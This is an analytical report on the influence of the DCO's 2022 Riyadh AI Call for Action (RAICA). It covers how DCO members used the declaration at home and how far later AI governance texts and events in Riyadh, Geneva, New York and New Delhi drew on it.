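The DCO's secretariat still treats RAICA as a foundation of its work. It calls the declaration its "reference" for responsible AI, and in July 2026 the DCO described the Guidebook as "grounded in" both RAICA and the principles.

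The ministers have not named RAICA in an assembly declaration since January 2024. They left it out in February 2025, when they adopted the principles, and again in February 2026, although they subtitled that year's Kuwait Declaration "Responsible AI for Global Digital Prosperity". They endorsed the Guidebook there and described it as a way to turn the principles into national policy, law and strategy.

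The DCO's members still referred to earlier decisions. In 2025 they reaffirmed the strategic roadmap for 2030 and the plan for sharing data across borders that they had endorsed the year before. In 2026 they reaffirmed the four-year agenda from 2025.

The most likely explanation is that the principles have replaced RAICA. In their 2025 declaration, published by the DCO, ministers adopted the principles "as a reference", the same word the secretariat uses for RAICA. All sixteen members had adopted the principles, while only eleven had signed RAICA, and the principles are more specific about ethics. But the ministers may not have chosen deliberately. Officials usually draft such texts, and they may have cited the newest document on the subject.

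### What the signatories did at home

In *Responsible AI Governance* (2025), the DCO sorted its members by how developed their national AI policies were. Seven of RAICA's eleven signatories had clear roadmaps: Bahrain, Cyprus, Jordan, Nigeria, Oman, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. Morocco and Pakistan were still working on theirs, and Djibouti and Kuwait had no formal strategy. The DCO wrote the report before it had finished the Evaluator, so these counts predate July 2025, and some governments may have advanced their policies since.

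The DCO also judged that Morocco, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia were ahead of some other members in building ethics and human rights into their AI policies, even though Morocco did not yet have a finished AI strategy.

None of this shows that RAICA caused anything. The tally does not give the dates of the strategies, so a strategy written before September 2022 counts the same as one written because of RAICA. Governments also had other reasons to act, including the arrival of ChatGPT and, for Cyprus, the EU's binding AI Act.

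Of the five members that did not sign, Ghana and Qatar had clear roadmaps, Bangladesh and Greece were drafting policies, and The Gambia had no strategy. That is 40% with a roadmap, compared with 64% of signatories (seven of eleven). The comparison is rough, because one more finished strategy among the non-signatories would raise their share to 60%, and the two groups also differ in wealth and in how long they have belonged to the DCO.

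A national strategy that cites RAICA or adopts one of its commitments would be better evidence. The DCO's executive summary, however, describes Djibouti, The Gambia and Kuwait as drawing on other frameworks, such as the OECD's principles, the EU's AI Act and the African Union's AI strategy. Djibouti and Kuwait had both signed RAICA, and with no strategies of their own, they had the most use for a shared text to start from.

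## Whether the declaration influenced AI governance outside the DCO

RAICA has had very little detectable influence outside the DCO. Influence here means that another body cited RAICA or borrowed its wording, a government outside the DCO signed it, or someone founded an institution because of it.

Shared themes are not evidence of RAICA's influence, because governments had been discussing the digital divide since at least the UN's World Summit on the Information Society in 2003 and 2005, and inclusion is also a theme of the OECD and UNESCO texts. AAP's *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action to Guarantee AI Innovation*, a release about the 2024 summit, again called for AI "for the good of humanity". But that phrase was the theme of the 2022 summit as well as RAICA's objective, so its reuse is weak evidence of RAICA's influence.

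No government outside the DCO appears to have signed RAICA. Any influence would therefore have to show up in later texts or institutions.

### Later declarations from Riyadh

Three later AI texts are easy to confuse with RAICA because Saudi bodies helped issue all of them and launched them in Riyadh.

| Text | Issued by | Endorsed by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAICA (September 2022) | DCO member states | The eleven signatories | AI for development |
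| Riyadh Charter (September 2024) | ICESCO and SDAIA | 53 ICESCO member states | AI ethics in line with Islamic values |
| Riyadh Declaration (December 2024) | Saudi Arabia | No states listed | AI, digital identity and online safety |
| Joint declaration (September 2026) | Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and the research centre ICAIRE | A ministerial session at a UNESCO forum | Cooperation on ethical AI |

SDAIA and ICESCO launched the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World at the third Global AI Summit, almost exactly two years after ministers signed RAICA at the second. ICESCO's member states approved it unanimously at a meeting in Tunisia, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025).

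In December 2025 the two bodies signed an agreement to put the Charter into practice. ICESCO (2025) reported that the Charter's principles cover fairness, privacy, safety, transparency, accountability, humanity, and benefits to society and the environment. If the Charter borrowed from a Saudi-backed text of 2022, the source is more likely to be SDAIA's national AI Ethics Principles than the Riyadh declaration, because SDAIA also helped finalize the Charter.

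ICESCO's paper for education ministers on how it made the Charter, *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), does not mention RAICA, although the timing might suggest a link. ICESCO's executive council ordered work on the Charter in December 2022, only three months after the signing. The paper names seven international frameworks as inspiration, including the OECD and UNESCO recommendations and a 2024 declaration on AI and human rights from Jeddah. It also lists national documents, among them the Saudi AI Ethics Principles and a code of ethics that Jordan introduced in September 2022.

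ICESCO presented the international list as a selection, so it may not be complete. But ICESCO's staff had clearly looked at what two of RAICA's signatories produced around the time of the signing, so they may well have known about RAICA and not found it useful. They prioritized ethical declarations over national strategies, which they regarded as mainly plans for industry and the economy. RAICA emphasizes infrastructure, skills and start-ups, so it has a lot in common with those strategies.

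ICESCO also complained that existing ethical charters were too general and did not distinguish between public and commercial uses of AI. Both complaints apply to RAICA, at least as the official summaries describe it.

RAICA could have had an informal influence that no list of sources would show. ICESCO held regional workshops on the Charter in Oman and Morocco, both RAICA signatories, and Oman's communications ministry helped organize the one in Muscat. An official who knew RAICA could have suggested ideas from it without citing it. There is no evidence that this happened, and most of the ideas an official would have been likely to suggest were already in the other texts on ICESCO's list.

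Saudi Arabia announced the Riyadh Declaration on 16 December 2024, at the start of the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Announces Riyadh Declaration for Inclusive, Innovative and Impactful AI* (2024). Its announcement at the forum does not establish that participants endorsed the text. The declaration ends with "Adopted in Riyadh in December 2024" but does not identify who adopted it. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists Saudi Arabia as the only implementer in its entry *Adopted Riyadh Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, Global Digital ID and Online Safety*.

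AI is one of three subjects in MCIT's *Riyadh Declaration*. The others are a global digital identity system, with a secure digital ID for every person by 2030, and online safety, which includes privacy, disinformation and the protection of children. The part on AI has a lot in common with RAICA. It calls for digital literacy, better access for marginalized people and a fair distribution of AI's benefits among countries.

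The text mentions neither RAICA nor the DCO, although the ministry that published it also represents Saudi Arabia in the DCO. The omission is not specific to RAICA, because the part on AI cites no earlier AI framework, not even UNESCO's.

UNESCO held its fourth global forum on the ethics of AI in Riyadh in September 2026. After a closed ministerial session, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and the Riyadh-based International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) announced a joint declaration. In it, they called for particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa, and for smaller gaps in access to AI infrastructure. Both concerns also appear in RAICA, but the participants stressed the importance of building on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026).

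The Saudi newspaper Okaz traces both ICAIRE and the Riyadh Charter to the kingdom's own work on AI ethics and its early support for UNESCO's Recommendation, rather than to RAICA. UNESCO has recognized ICAIRE as a "category 2" centre, which means it works under UNESCO's auspices without being part of the organization.

The 2022 summit also produced an agreement between SDAIA and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Access Partnership reported that the ITU would develop a Global AI Readiness Framework with funding from SDAIA. The framework would help governments compare their readiness for AI and learn from each other. This fits RAICA's aims, but the framework came from a separate agreement, so it does not count as a result of the declaration.

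### United Nations and summit texts

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, which member states adopted in September 2024, does not mention RAICA or the DCO. It would have been a natural place to cite RAICA, since its first objective is to close all digital divides and another is to improve the international governance of AI.

The Compact does refer to other work on AI. Member states promised to take UNESCO's Recommendation into account. They also asked the UN Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of financing AI skills and resources, drawing on a proposal for a global AI fund from an expert group, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. A negotiated text shows influence when governments name a specific proposal and ask someone to act on it, as they did here.

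For a government trying to close its digital divide, the Compact is also more useful than the summaries of RAICA. Member states committed to connecting the 2.6 billion people still offline and to developing, by 2030, ways to finance this. They also promised national surveys of digital inclusion that break results down by income, sex, race, ethnicity and other characteristics. Djibouti's ministry, in the earlier example, would have had to design such a survey itself. The Compact also provides for a progress report and a high-level review.

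RAICA is less likely to have influenced the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but it concentrates on the risks of the most capable AI systems, a subject missing from the summaries of RAICA.

The declaration of India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 is much closer to RAICA in subject. It also has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called "chakras". They include skills, social empowerment, economic growth and wider access to AI resources. The matching number is probably a coincidence, and the themes are too common to show influence. The full text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not mention RAICA.

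Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organizations, including the United States and China, had adopted the New Delhi Declaration when it came out. The ministry's list has since grown to 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Five of RAICA's eleven signatories are on it: Cyprus, Morocco, Oman, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. Bahrain, Djibouti, Jordan, Kuwait, Nigeria and Pakistan are not. Three of the five states that later joined the DCO also endorsed the declaration, bringing the total to eight of the organization's sixteen members.

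The DCO's members therefore did not act as a bloc on a non-binding declaration about subjects they had already agreed on. Some may have stayed out for unrelated reasons, possibly including Pakistan's poor relations with India. Still, New Delhi would have been a good opportunity for RAICA's signatories to show a strong common position if the declaration had given them one.

### The Geneva session of July 2026

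RAICA's clearest appearance at a wider international event came on 8 July 2026, when the DCO, SDAIA and ICAIRE held a session in Geneva alongside the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The DCO used the session to launch the guidebook for policymakers that it describes as based partly on RAICA. Cyprus Mail repeated that description in its report on the launch.

This citation of RAICA is weak evidence of outside influence, because the DCO was citing a declaration by its own members, and its two partners were a Saudi government agency and a centre based in Riyadh. The session was also a side event, held the day after the two-day UN dialogue ended. Governments had agreed to set up that dialogue in the Global Digital Compact. The session let the DCO present RAICA to policymakers, companies and researchers from outside the organization, but there is no sign that any of them adopted or endorsed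 it.

At the launch, the DCO's Secretary-General, AlYahya, said that "the world does not lack principles" but lacks the capacity to act on them, according to the DCO. This is a good argument for a guidebook, but it weakens the case for a declaration of principles. If governments already agree that AI should be responsible and inclusive, another text saying so adds little.

RAICA can be defended on this point because much of it is about building capacity through infrastructure and training. By AlYahya's standard, this is the most valuable part of RAICA, but it is also the part that most needed a budget, and the official summaries don't mention one.

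AlYahya also said that more than half the world's nations "are not holding the pen" while others write the rules for AI. This problem is different from a lack of capacity, because a country could have excellent engineers and data centres and still have no say in international standards. RAICA let eleven governments write their own text, but it gives them a say in global rules only if other governments use it.

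### Outside assessments

There appears to be no scholarly study or sustained criticism of RAICA. The Research Data Alliance's 2024 survey of AI policy contains a passage that reads like RAICA's preamble. This is the best sign that anyone outside the DCO paid attention to the declaration, but it does not show that the declaration changed anyone's policy.

The Riyadh Charter has attracted more attention. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a peer organization made up of religious scholars, discussed it at a council session as a moral guide for AI. An academic journal reprinted it in 2026 as *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World*.

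Access Partnership's note for industry, written after the 2022 summit, is the fullest outside discussion of RAICA, although only two paragraphs of it cover the declaration. They mostly summarize the pillars and measures, and add that member states will need to work with private companies to carry them out. The consultancy later worked with the DCO on AI ethics, so it is not a fully independent observer.

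Little has been written about RAICA itself, so arguments for and against its usefulness have to come from broader discussions. One argument in its favour is that smaller states gain influence by taking a shared position. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), a paper on the role of countries mostly outside Europe and North America, argues that closer coordination would help African countries deal with common problems and give them a stronger voice in global discussions of AI.

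The same reasoning could apply to RAICA's signatories. Djibouti or Rwanda would find it hard to get attention for an AI declaration of its own, and a text with eleven signatures carries more weight. But the signatories would have to keep coordinating after the signing to have much effect, and the split over the New Delhi text suggests that their coordination was limited. The paper also describes an African declaration on AI with a proposed $60 billion fund to support it. Even a proposed fund gives governments something specific to negotiate over, and the summaries of RAICA don't mention anything that specific.

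A less flattering view is that RAICA mainly served to raise Saudi Arabia's standing. Access Partnership made a milder version of this argument about the whole summit. It wrote that the agreements and declarations signed there underlined the kingdom's ambition to become a global AI hub, and it expected them to improve the country's AI performance and attract foreign investment. It presented these as benefits and did not suggest that RAICA's stated aims were insincere.

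Saudi-based organizers have been open about the value of hosting such events. The release on the 2024 summit, which AAP carried, described the kingdom as positioning itself as a global leader in AI. Two years later, ICAIRE said that hosting the UNESCO forum affirmed Riyadh's "advanced standing" in AI governance (Hassan, 2026, *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*).

The two views are compatible, since a declaration can bring its host prestige and also help the other signatories. Prestige probably explains some of the publicity in 2022, when RAICA gave SDAIA a multinational agreement to announce on the first day of its summit, but it does not explain why ten other governments signed. They may have valued a common position, or they may have seen no reason to refuse a non-binding text with aims that were easy to accept.
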